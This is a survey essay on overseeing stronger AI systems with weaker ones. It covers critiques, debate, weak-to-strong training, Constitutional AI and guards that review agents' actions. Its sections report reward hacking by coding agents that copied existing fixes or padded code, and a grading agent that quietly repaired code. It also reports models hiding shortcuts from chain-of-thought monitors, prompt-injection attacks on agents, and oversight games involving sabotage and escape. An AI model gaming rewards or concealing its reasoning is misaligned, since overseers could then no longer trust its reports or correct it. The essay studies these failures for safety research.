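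On IFEval, the average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions that the model hadn't trained on, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7%. Both higher figures are the best scores from repeated tests during training, which overstates the gains. The IFEval gain lasted to the end of training, but the science score finished at 39.3%, about one point above where it began.

The filter is a bigger problem, because step 4 needs an answer key. An overseer who has the key can already judge the answers, and the method is meant to help overseers who can't. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of training on critiques from the effect of selecting critiques that led to right answers. A developer could filter on questions with known answers and hope that the habit carries over to harder ones, but Jin and colleagues tested only new questions of the same kind.

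With an answer key, even a weaker model's rewritten answers can be useful. In *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a weaker Qwen model rewrote a stronger model's answers using critiques based on the correct answers. Training on these rewrites raised the stronger model's average score by 12.3 points, to 65.6%. Training with a numerical reward instead raised it to 63.8%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the rewrites.

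### Critiques for a person who has to judge

A critique can also go to the overseer, who then decides whether to accept the work. Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every fault they could find in a summary, with some working alone and others seeing eight critiques by a model. Some of the summaries contained a subtle flaw that the writer had planted and recorded. People working alone found 27% of the planted flaws, and those with the model's critiques found 45%.

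A reader who believes every critique will also report flaws that aren't there. To check for this, the writers of the misleading summaries judged whether each reported flaw was valid. They accepted 73% of the flaws reported by people working alone and 71% of those reported with help, so the extra flaws found with help were mostly real.

These people were capable of the task, though. It took them ten minutes at most, and Saunders and colleagues say it wasn't very hard. Their result shows that critiques help overseers find flaws they missed but could have found themselves, which is easier than helping them find flaws they couldn't have.

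The same researchers measured whether models put into words everything they notice. A model wrote two summaries, and the researchers compared the quality of three choices:

- **Generating:** an average summary, with no selection.
- **Discriminating:** the summary that the model itself scored as less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critiquing:** the summary that came off better after the model had criticised both and a person had judged how serious the valid criticisms were.

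Summaries selected by either method were better than average. Selecting by discrimination also worked better than selecting by critique, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. The models seem to have had relevant knowledge that didn't appear in their critiques. Another possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that a model might recognise a careless writer's style and mark the summary down without finding a specific fault.

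The result varied with the task. Discriminating also did better than critiquing on a logic puzzle, but critiquing did better on addition and reading comprehension. Where discriminating does better, requiring overseers to explain every rejection would throw away some good rejections, although nobody can check a rejection that has no explanation.

### CriticGPT and its invented faults

OpenAI later trained a critic for a harder task, finding faults in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this critic, CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write the kind they rated highly. To keep the bugs hard to find, the researchers asked contractors to check that an existing AI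 critic missed each one at least once in three tries.

CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. ChatGPT without CriticGPT's training also caught more of these bugs than the reviewers did. When the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes rather than planted bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

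CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and did so more often than people. The two tendencies go together, because a critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs and invents more false ones. McAleese and colleagues made the balance adjustable by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + λ × number of passages criticised

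A higher λ produces longer critiques, which miss fewer problems but contain more false claims. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best training data. This is a serious gap for a weak overseer, because someone who can't recognise a false claim needs a critic that makes few of them.

People who could recognise false claims improved CriticGPT's results. Contractors who started from its comments often deleted some. Together, contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs, though still more than people working without it. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a second contractor preferred the team's critique to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

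McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, they showed the critique to another person, who marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person did so in 6% of cases. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so some of the difference comes from selecting suspicious answers rather than explaining what was wrong with them. The study didn't test whether a model trained on the improved judgments would write better code.

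### A strong critic and a weak judge

A weak judge could also get help from a critic as strong as the system under review, as in Irving and colleagues' proposal for debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on competition programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind coloured grids. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. Another copy said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the answer right or wrong. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer.

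Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything. The fourth column below gives the share of tasks that the strong model and the judge each solve alone. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct debate verdicts that rested on its own checking and not just on a summary of the debaters' claims.

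| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone | Change in judge's score | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% |

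The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairs. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. Neither was true in the two unsuccessful pairs, so we can't tell from five pairs which condition matters more. The capability gap doesn't explain which pairs succeeded. The first two pairs have almost the same gap in solving ability, about nine points, but the critic helped only one of them. The two Gemini models had the widest gap and one of the biggest gains. The judge in that pair solves only an eighth of the puzzles, so it would have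 been nearly useless if it had to answer first.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single critique worked about as well as a debate and used fewer resources. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and on the successful pairs the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own, so the weak judge may have added little. A developer with a critic that good could use its verdicts directly. The judge would be useful if the critic sometimes lied and the judge caught it, but the critics in this experiment had no incentive to lie. The tasks also suited a weak judge, which can trace a program on a suggested input or compare a rule with a grid.

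### Letting the experts settle it

Debate did much worse on expert-level exam questions in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study used 620 multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each model defended its first answer for up to five turns. In the alternative method, the two models looked for the crux, the specific point causing their disagreement, and either could change its answer. A weak judge then gave the final answer.

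| Who answered | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| The judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| The judge after reading two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| The judge after the models tried to agree | 62.1% |
| The stronger of the two models alone | 64.6% |

Debate raised the judges' scores well above what they got unaided, but one of the two answers debated was always right, so choosing at random would have scored 50%. These judges evidently couldn't tell which debater was right. Seeking agreement worked better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models and questions. Its advantage was largest for the weakest judges, while somewhat stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

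The judge contributed very little to the success. On at least 96% of the questions, at least one pair of models agreed on an answer, and when a pair agreed, the judge in the researchers' check adopted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. In effect, the overseen models reviewed each other and the judge approved the result. On average, the developer would have done slightly better by always accepting the stronger model's answer.

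The two pairs of models behind that average performed differently. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, agreement reached 67.6%, better than Kimi's 64.9% alone. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it reached 56.5%, below Claude's 64.4%, and the models more often settled on the wrong answer together. Jiang, Chen and colleagues assume that the models are honest. If two models shared a mistake or a wish to deceive, a judge that endorses whatever they agree on would offer no protection.

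### How success falls as the gap widens

Most of these experiments compare a few pairs of models. Engels instead ran games between many models of different strengths, in which one player tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. General ability came from the ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' replies. Each model also received a separate rating for each role in each game. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, then

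chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system it oversees wins half of their games, and one rated 400 points lower wins one in eleven. A 400-point lead in general ability doesn't always give a 400-point lead in a particular game, so Engels fitted a line for each role showing how much skill at the game rises with general ability.

| Game | What the overseer does | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
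|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Questions the other players and votes out the suspected culprit | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Decides whether a program contains hidden sabotage | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plans moves to stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks best, but it is the least informative because a judge who picks at random is right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

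The estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of four steps succeeds 85% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds about 52% of the time (0.85⁴). Engels chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game, and success still generally fell as the capability gap grew.

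The reasons for the decline differ between games. In Backdoor Code, stronger models beat the overseer more often mainly because their sabotaged programs were more likely to work. Their working programs were no harder to detect than those from weaker models. In debate, stronger debaters gained no advantage over the judge, presumably because they faced each other, and the judge's success depended on its own ability. The percentages therefore don't reliably predict the results of other kinds of oversight. They also come from models that were role-playing, and in Wargames another model decided whether the escape had succeeded.

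Engels's overseers vote, judge or make moves in a game, and none criticises or rewrites a draft. None of these experiments gave the same overseer a series of increasingly capable authors and compared its verdicts, critiques, suggestions and replacements on the same tasks. Jin and colleagues' AIME result comes closest, but it compares a weak model's critiques with its own answers at only one capability gap. A fuller comparison would also need two controls, fresh attempts and revision without a critique, with the same amount of computation for each.

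Proposing alternatives is the least understood of these roles. Xie and colleagues' model wrote critiques containing an analysis, a list of improvements and a verdict. The system being critiqued received all three, so the critiques' success doesn't show whether a weak overseer should propose a fix or only describe the fault.

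## Experiments on training with verdicts, critiques or rewritten answers

An overseer's verdicts, critiques and rewritten answers each change the overseen system in a different way when they become part of its training.

### How a model learns from each role

A verdict enters training as a reward. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, the model makes several attempts at the same task. In a simple version, training then calculates

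advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the online shop's coding model writes four rating functions. The overseer accepts a correct one and one that crashes on an empty list, and rejects the other two. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, both accepted functions have an advantage of +0.5, so training encourages the faulty function as strongly as the correct one. If the overseer rejects all four, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

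Because the model supplies the attempts, it can learn to write functions that the overseer can recognise as good but couldn't have written. The overseer's ability to tell good attempts from bad limits what the model learns.

A rewritten answer usually serves as an example to imitate. For a task x and a rewritten answer y, training reduces

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y before t)

which means making each word of the rewrite more probable, given the words before it. The model can learn from such an example even if all its own attempts fail. But the loss treats the overseer's errors like any other words, and a perfect imitator would be exactly as good as the overseer.

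A critique isn't an answer, so it normally works through a revision, which then becomes an example or earns a reward of its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, the published account of Critique-GRPO, argue that critiques can greatly reduce the amount of searching a model has to do. Suppose a solution has L steps and each step has S options, only one of them right:

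| What the overseer provides | Attempts needed, at worst | With L = 5 and S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is right | about S^L | 100,000 |
| The first step that went wrong | about S × L | 50 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | about L | 5 |

By this argument, a model learns more from a suggested fix than from a description of the fault, and far more from either than from a verdict. The calculation assumes that the overseer always identifies the faulty step correctly. A weak overseer that blames a correct step makes the model search in the wrong place.

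### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic combined these signals in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a model to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label them. Instead, people wrote a short list of principles, the constitution, and a model applied them.

The first stage produced examples for imitation:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt written to provoke a harmful reply.
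2. The same model criticises its answer in the light of one of the principles.
3. It rewrites the answer, and the last two steps repeat with other principles.
4. Training teaches a model to imitate the rewritten answers.

In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores as rewards. Human preferences still determined what counted as helpful.

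The researchers also tested whether the first-stage critiques were necessary by having models rewrite their answers without them. Critiques made small models' rewrites less harmful but had no noticeable effect for large models. Many of the large model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet its rewrites were still generally better than the original answers. As with Saunders and colleagues' summaries, much of the benefit seems to have come from giving the model a second attempt.

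Training for too long on the second stage's rewards led to reward hacking. Models became harsh with users who had asked for something harmful, or added stock reassurances to most of their replies. The reward model evidently gave these unwanted replies high scores.

*Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a long document that replaces Anthropic's earlier list of separate principles and gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Anthropic has also extended the constitution's use in training. Claude uses it to produce several kinds of training material, including texts that explain the constitution, conversations in which it matters, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. Training therefore still includes both examples to imitate and AI preferences. The announcement doesn't give figures for how much each contributes, so it doesn't show which works better.

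### Imitating a weaker overseer

In Constitutional AI the overseer was about as capable as the system. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested imitation of a much weaker overseer in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. To measure the result, they calculated

share of gap recovered = (student − overseer) / (ceiling − overseer)

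where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the overseer scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The student often did better than its teacher, which *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out is counterintuitive, because training explicitly pushes the student to reproduce the weak model's labels. With an overseer at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered only roughly a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the task most like an overseer's job.

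A student can become more accurate than the overseer that trains it if the overseer's errors follow no pattern the student can learn. Suppose the overseer mislabels a random 30% of yes-or-no examples. A student that learns the most common label for each kind of example will get nearly everything right. But if the overseer consistently mislabels functions that receive an empty list, the student will learn to mislabel them too.

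Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for linear learners, a simple class of models. In the clearest case, they split the overseer's error into a part e₁ that the student can represent and a part e₂ that it can't. With errors measured as mean squares,

overseer's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student's error = ‖e₁‖² + A

where A is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student inherits e₁ in full and filters out e₂, so it beats the overseer if ‖e₂‖² is greater than A. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of overseers have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 after learning from one set and 6 after learning from the other. The most accurate overseer may therefore be a poor teacher.

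Li and Cai also prove that a developer can't always tell from unlabelled data whether this filtering has worked. They construct two situations in which the inputs, the overseers' answers and the trained students are identical, but the correct answers differ. Training on one overseer's answers reduces the error by 3 in the first situation and increases it by 1 in the second. A developer needs at least some correct answers to tell the two apart, and on the hardest tasks an overseer may not have any.

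A student can also lose the benefit by imitating its weak overseer too closely. In experiments with small neural networks, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) found that a student could reach almost no error on new examples while still disagreeing with some of the weak labels it was trained on. When training continued until the student matched every label, its error rose close to the weak model's. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students of weak overseers still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and that wrong labels given with high confidence can destabilise training when the data changes.

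These results don't transfer directly to rewritten answers. Each label is a single choice, so the student can average over thousands of them, whereas a rewritten program contains hundreds of interdependent choices, and there may be no other rewrite of the same program to offset a mistake. In Critique-GRPO, a weaker Qwen model's rewrites helped a stronger one, but the weaker model had been given the correct answers.

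### Verdicts, critiques and imitation compared

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the three signals, using mathematics and science questions with known answers. They began with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a small model that they had already trained with rewards for correct answers. It still failed all four of its attempts on 29% of the training questions. They asked it to revise these failed answers after one of three kinds of feedback:

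- A statement that the answer was wrong led to a correct revision on 7.1% of the questions.
- The same statement with the right answer added did no better, at 6.9%.
- A reasoned critique that went through the solution step by step led to a correct revision on 55.4%.

The first kind of feedback roughly controls for the effect of a second look, so most of the third figure must come from the critiques. But a stronger model's step-by-step critique can reveal the correct step, and then the model receiving it is partly copying the critic's solution.

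Critique-GRPO uses these revisions when a model would learn nothing from a verdict. If all of the model's attempts at a question fail, it revises them with the help of critiques, and a selection of the revisions joins the original attempts in the group. Correct revisions then have a positive advantage. The table shows average scores on eight sets of questions after different kinds of training.

| What the model learned from | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
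|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Imitating expert solutions | 33.0% | 56.3% |
| Imitating critiques | 34.8% | 54.2% |
| Imitating correct revisions | 35.2% | 59.5% |
| Rewards alone (the better of two methods) | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Rewards, with revisions after "incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Rewards, with revisions after the right answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Rewards, with revisions after reasoned critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

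Training with rewards worked much better than any form of imitation, including imitation of expert solutions. The rewards came from checking answers against a known key, which is the best case for a verdict. Adding revisions based on reasoned critiques gained about four more points.

Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time to the smaller model's training. Of the 4.4 points it gained over training on rewards alone, 0.6 came from adding critiques and revisions, and 0.7 from choosing better revisions. The other 3.1 came from giving extra weight to wording in the revisions that the model had assigned a low probability. This weighting requires revisions, but most of the gain came from how training used them, not from adding them.

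The critic didn't have to be stronger than the model it critiqued. The smaller trained model's average rose slightly, from 47.1% to 48.0%, when a specialised 7-billion-parameter critic replaced GPT-4o. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% with its own critiques. These results are encouraging for weaker overseers, but they cover only questions whose answers are easy to check.

### When the system outgrows the reward

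Developers training coding agents usually can't compare the agent's solution with a single right answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, claims that verifying a coding agent's solution has become harder than generating one. It argues that every checker measures only a stand-in for what the user wants, and that training widens the gap between the two as the agent improves.

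Its clearest evidence concerns software repairs. The agent earned a reward if its repair passed a set of tests, but the tests checked only the finished code, so an agent could pass by finding an existing solution instead of working out the repair. In one analysis, attempts that did this passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% of all attempts, so the reward favoured the shortcut.

The team then added a monitor that read the record of everything the agent had done and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. Another agent regularly inspected new attempts for shortcuts that the monitor didn't yet cover. On average over three sets of repair tasks, the results after training were:

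| Share of attempts | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests with a shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the first two. Anyone who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse. The fall to 0.56% may be overstated, because the same monitor shaped the training and counted the shortcuts. Any shortcut it can't detect appears in the first row as honest work.

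The Qwen team studied three other kinds of checker. For web pages, a model scored the code and screenshots against a list of criteria. During training, agents learned to raise this score by writing longer code, but they didn't learn to do so when the judge instead operated the page in a browser and scored what happened.

The third checker was users' reactions. The team collected about 125,000 sessions between programmers and a coding assistant, and had a model label each user reply as approving, neutral or disapproving. Training on these labels raised the share of repairs completed on one benchmark from 54.2% to 59.8%. But discarding every passage that a user had disapproved of lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%. The rejected work evidently contained a lot worth learning, and a bare "reject" from an overseer doesn't distinguish those parts from the mistake.

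The fourth checker was an agent that assessed whole programs built from a written description. It sometimes repaired the code before grading it, which hid the defects it was supposed to find and meant the grade no longer described what the author had written. The team changed the instructions to prevent this and two other kinds of bias. The agent's grades then agreed slightly better with hidden tests on most measures, but it became a little worse at picking the best of several programs.

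The Qwen team's results show that a checker that looks adequate at the start of training can become inadequate later. They don't directly establish that verifying is harder than generating, because the team didn't measure the same model's ability at both. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the system improves. That conclusion is too strong for formal proof, where Lean's rules don't have to change when the proof writer gets better, but it fits work whose requirements nobody has fully written down.

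*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) improved training with a weak judge by adding to the judge's criteria over time. With a fixed list of criteria for short stories, the model's training reward rose steadily, but the quality of its stories, according to a stronger judge, stopped improving. The new method used a frozen copy of the original model to compare pairs of stories, and gave it another criterion every 100 training steps, which then counted for half the reward. The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The judge's verdicts had therefore helped train a better writer than the judge itself. However, people had chosen the criteria, and the method doesn't guarantee that the model won't learn to exploit them.

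### A penalty on written reasoning

The Qwen team's monitor read the agent's actions, but many models also write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o could catch reward hacking by o3-mini, a stronger model, by reading its reasoning, and that this worked far better than reading only its actions and outputs. OpenAI also trained agents with a penalty for mentioning shortcuts in their reasoning. A little of this training improved the agents, but with more of it they kept taking shortcuts and stopped revealing them in their reasoning.

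Google saw a similar pattern in a training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

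The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. It left the overseer with a worse system and less information about it. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

Penalising only a model's final output may still affect its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tested a model on puzzles about which objects set off a detector, and penalised it for using the word "detector" in its final output. Such training can make the word rarer in the reasoning too, even though the reasoning carried no penalty. An overseer that grades only outputs may therefore still lose some of the evidence it relies on. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let monitors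 catch misbehaviour were weakening in the systems it tests.

### Would critiques and rewrites be exploited too?

Reward hacking requires a score that the system can raise. Zhou's model learned to write convincing errors because it was rewarded for its judge's approval. A model that only imitates an overseer's rewrites gains nothing by fooling the overseer. But it also learns the overseer's mistakes, and a much stronger system may have to unlearn better habits to imitate the overseer.

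The pressure returns when verdicts decide which rewrites to keep. Suppose an overseer rewrites the shop's function ten times, a judge picks the version it rates highest, and training repeats this for many rounds. The training examples will gradually fill with whatever the judge overrates, even though the model never receives a reward.

The effect of training with critiques depends on what the model is rewarded for. In Critique-GRPO, the critique only prompts a revision, which is then graded separately to determine its reward. If the grading is sound, a misleading critique mostly wastes an attempt. But if the same weak overseer writes the critique and grades the revision, the model can learn to satisfy the critique without fixing the fault. For example, when told that its code should handle empty lists, the model might just add a code comment saying that it does.

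A developer could also reward the author directly for receiving fewer or milder critiques. This would turn the critique into a verdict, and the author could learn to write work in which that particular critic finds nothing wrong. Critiques have an advantage over scores because another person or model can check their claims. Checking those claims would expose faults that the critic invented, but not the faults it missed, which are the ones that benefit an author that is gaming the reward.

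These predictions are based on how the training works. None of the experiments trained copies of one system separately on the same weak overseer's verdicts, critiques and rewrites, then counted the shortcuts each copy took. Critique-GRPO comes closest, but it measured accuracy on questions with an answer key, where there was little opportunity for deception. A proper test would need correct answers that were hidden from the overseer and not used in training, and enough training for the system to find the overseer's weaknesses.

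## Trials and deployments of reviewers for code and agent actions

An overseer of a released system can no longer change the model, but it can decide which of the model's actions go ahead. Developers use the term "guard" for an overseer that checks an agent's actions before they run. A guard that denied every action would be safe but useless, so researchers measure both how much harm gets past the guard and how much of the user's work the agent still finishes.

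### Stopping the agent or explaining the problem

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that reads an agent's history and next proposed action, writes a short analysis, and then rates the action as safe, controversial or unsafe. In one setup, the task ended as soon as the guard detected a problem. In the other, the agent received the guard's output and could choose a different action.

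They tested both on AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks during which an attacker tries to divert the agent.

| Agent | What the guard did | User's tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guard | 26.87% | 56.16% |
| | Ended the task | 20.79% | 0.95% |
| | Gave feedback | 42.78% | 1.16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No guard | 42.57% | 17.59% |
| | Ended the task | 36.46% | 1.05% |
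| | Gave feedback | 42.72% | 1.79% |

With GPT-4o, the agent did twice as much useful work when given feedback as when the task was ended, and almost no additional attacks succeeded. It also did better than with no guard, probably because attacks no longer distracted it from the user's task. With the Qwen agent, feedback only restored the work lost by ending tasks. Results also varied on ASB, a second benchmark, where feedback raised GPT-4o's completion rate from 2.8% to 18.9% in one part and from 46.6% to 49.0% in another.

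The comparison is flawed because the version that ended tasks also ran a separate filter on the agent's inputs, and that filter may have caused some of the lost work.

Feedback also helps only if the guard is usually right. When Mou and colleagues put two other guard models into the same feedback loop, GPT-4o completed 24.9% and 22.4% of its AgentDojo tasks, less than with no guard. The better of these two guards had caught 97% of unsafe actions in recorded AgentDojo sessions but classified only 61% of all actions correctly. It must therefore have raised many false alarms, and an agent that acts on a false alarm gives up an action that would have worked.

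Mou and colleagues tested whether the explanation mattered by giving the Qwen agent either the guard's bare rating or its full output, this time on ASB. Without a guard, 86.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 52.3% of its tasks. With the bare rating, 26.0% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 52.5% of its tasks. With the full output, the figures were 7.0% and 58.1%. The rating alone therefore prevented most of the attacks but barely changed task completion. Adding the explanation improved both results, whereas in most of the puzzles Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4, a detailed account of the error had added little to a bare rejection.

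The explanation may have reduced attacks because this guard only advises the agent, whereas a guard that can block an action doesn't need to persuade the agent. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take this guard's feedback into account.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared advisory and enforced versions of a guardrail in which a model predicted the consequences of an action the agent was considering. In the advisory version, the agent could ask for a prediction and ignore it. In the enforced version, a gate blocked actions predicted to have dangerous consequences, and the agent had to revise them.

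On office-style computer tasks, advice changed the safety scores of four agents by between −3.4 and +2.6 points out of 100. The gate raised all four scores, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but three of the agents completed less of their work, and the system used about six times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety for only one of the four agents.

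Zhao and colleagues then replaced the gate's feedback with irrelevant text. In the office tasks, one agent's safety score was 3.5 points higher than with real feedback, but its task completion score was 10.5 points lower. Apparently the gate kept the agent safe by stopping it regardless of the feedback, but the agent needed a sensible explanation to find another way to finish the job.

### Denials from a sound verifier

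*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares bare and explained denials more cleanly, because the same checker had the same power to block in both conditions. The researchers tested five Qwen models as customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a phone company. They wrote 45 of the companies' rules in Lean, and a program checked every proposed action against them. The program is a sound verifier for these rules. It let no forbidden action through, while the same agents without it carried out at least 33.

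After a bare denial, the agent knew only that its action hadn't run. An explained denial also included the rule the agent had broken and a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation first.

| | No guard | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked attempts | – | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that the agent later carried out properly | – | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |

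With explanations, the agents wasted fewer attempts and recovered from more denials. Chance alone would produce a difference in recovery this large about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). The two-point rise in completed tasks could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Even with explanations, over 90% of denied actions never went ahead, partly because the rules forbade some of them in any form.

Sankar and colleagues also tested whether the checker could suggest an alternative. After a denial, a search program tried small changes to the action to find a version it could prove the rules allowed. Of 1,613 denials, 252 resulted from a detail that such a change might fix. The program found a permitted version for 88 of these, typically in two milliseconds. Most of the permitted versions sent a refund to the customer's original payment method.

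The search ran on recordings, so no agent received any of these suggestions. In 22 of the 88 cases the agent later made the same change itself, and it completed 16 of those tasks. It completed only 7 of the other 66. This suggests that the fixes were useful, although an agent that finds the right fix may also be doing better on the task in general. Proof that an action breaks no rule doesn't show that the customer wants it. The program's designers have to specify which changes would preserve the customer's intention, and they can get that wrong.

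Like a proof checker, this program stays just as effective as the agent improves, as long as people have written the right rules and it checks every action. Most guards are language models and lack this advantage.

### Guards with three verdicts

The guard that Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* chooses whether to let an action proceed, ask the agent to revise its plan, or have it refuse the task. Averaged over four agents on ASB, the guard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 74.5% to 10.4% and raised the share of tasks completed from 28.5% to 68.6%.

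The third verdict is useful only if the guard gives it in the right cases. Sun and colleagues trained their guard on examples of plans worth revising. When they put an untrained version of the model in the same loop, successful attacks fell even further, to about 5.5%, but the agents completed only 26% of their tasks. The untrained guard tended to treat a partly unsafe task as wholly unsafe.

Sun and colleagues also ran ToolSafe with three agents that Mou and colleagues hadn't tried. It kept the attack success rate to 3% to 10%, but the agents completed only 1.5% to 16% of their tasks. ToolSafe is a rival to Sun and colleagues' own method, but their results are a reason not to expect GPT-4o's gains on AgentDojo everywhere.

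Guards can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a guard that checks each tool call for missing or invalid details, skipped steps and needless actions. It allows the action, blocks it or gives corrective feedback, such as pointing out a missing user ID. The agent can retry twice. If the problem remains, the guard blocks the action and alerts a person, who receives the whole history.

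The researchers tested the guard on 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and customer service. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 handled 429 scenarios correctly and failed 151. With it, the model succeeded on 30 of the 151 it had failed, but failed 2 of the 429 it had handled correctly. Across six models, the guard raised scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points, more than adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt did.

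The guard ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model than the Opus agent it checked, so this is some evidence that a weaker overseer can help. It repaired about 20% of failures and spoiled about 0.5% of successes. By the condition for revision, r / b > p / (1 − p), an overseer with those rates would help any agent that is right less than about 97.7% of the time. But a better agent's failures would probably be harder to repair, which would lower that limit.

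Naik and colleagues didn't test a guard that could only block, so their results can't show how much of the benefit came from the feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also helped write the scenarios and scored the results. It agreed with people on 56 of the 60 scores that the researchers checked, but a guard and a judge that run on the same model may share a mistaken idea of what the agent should do. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the agent platforms in the study.

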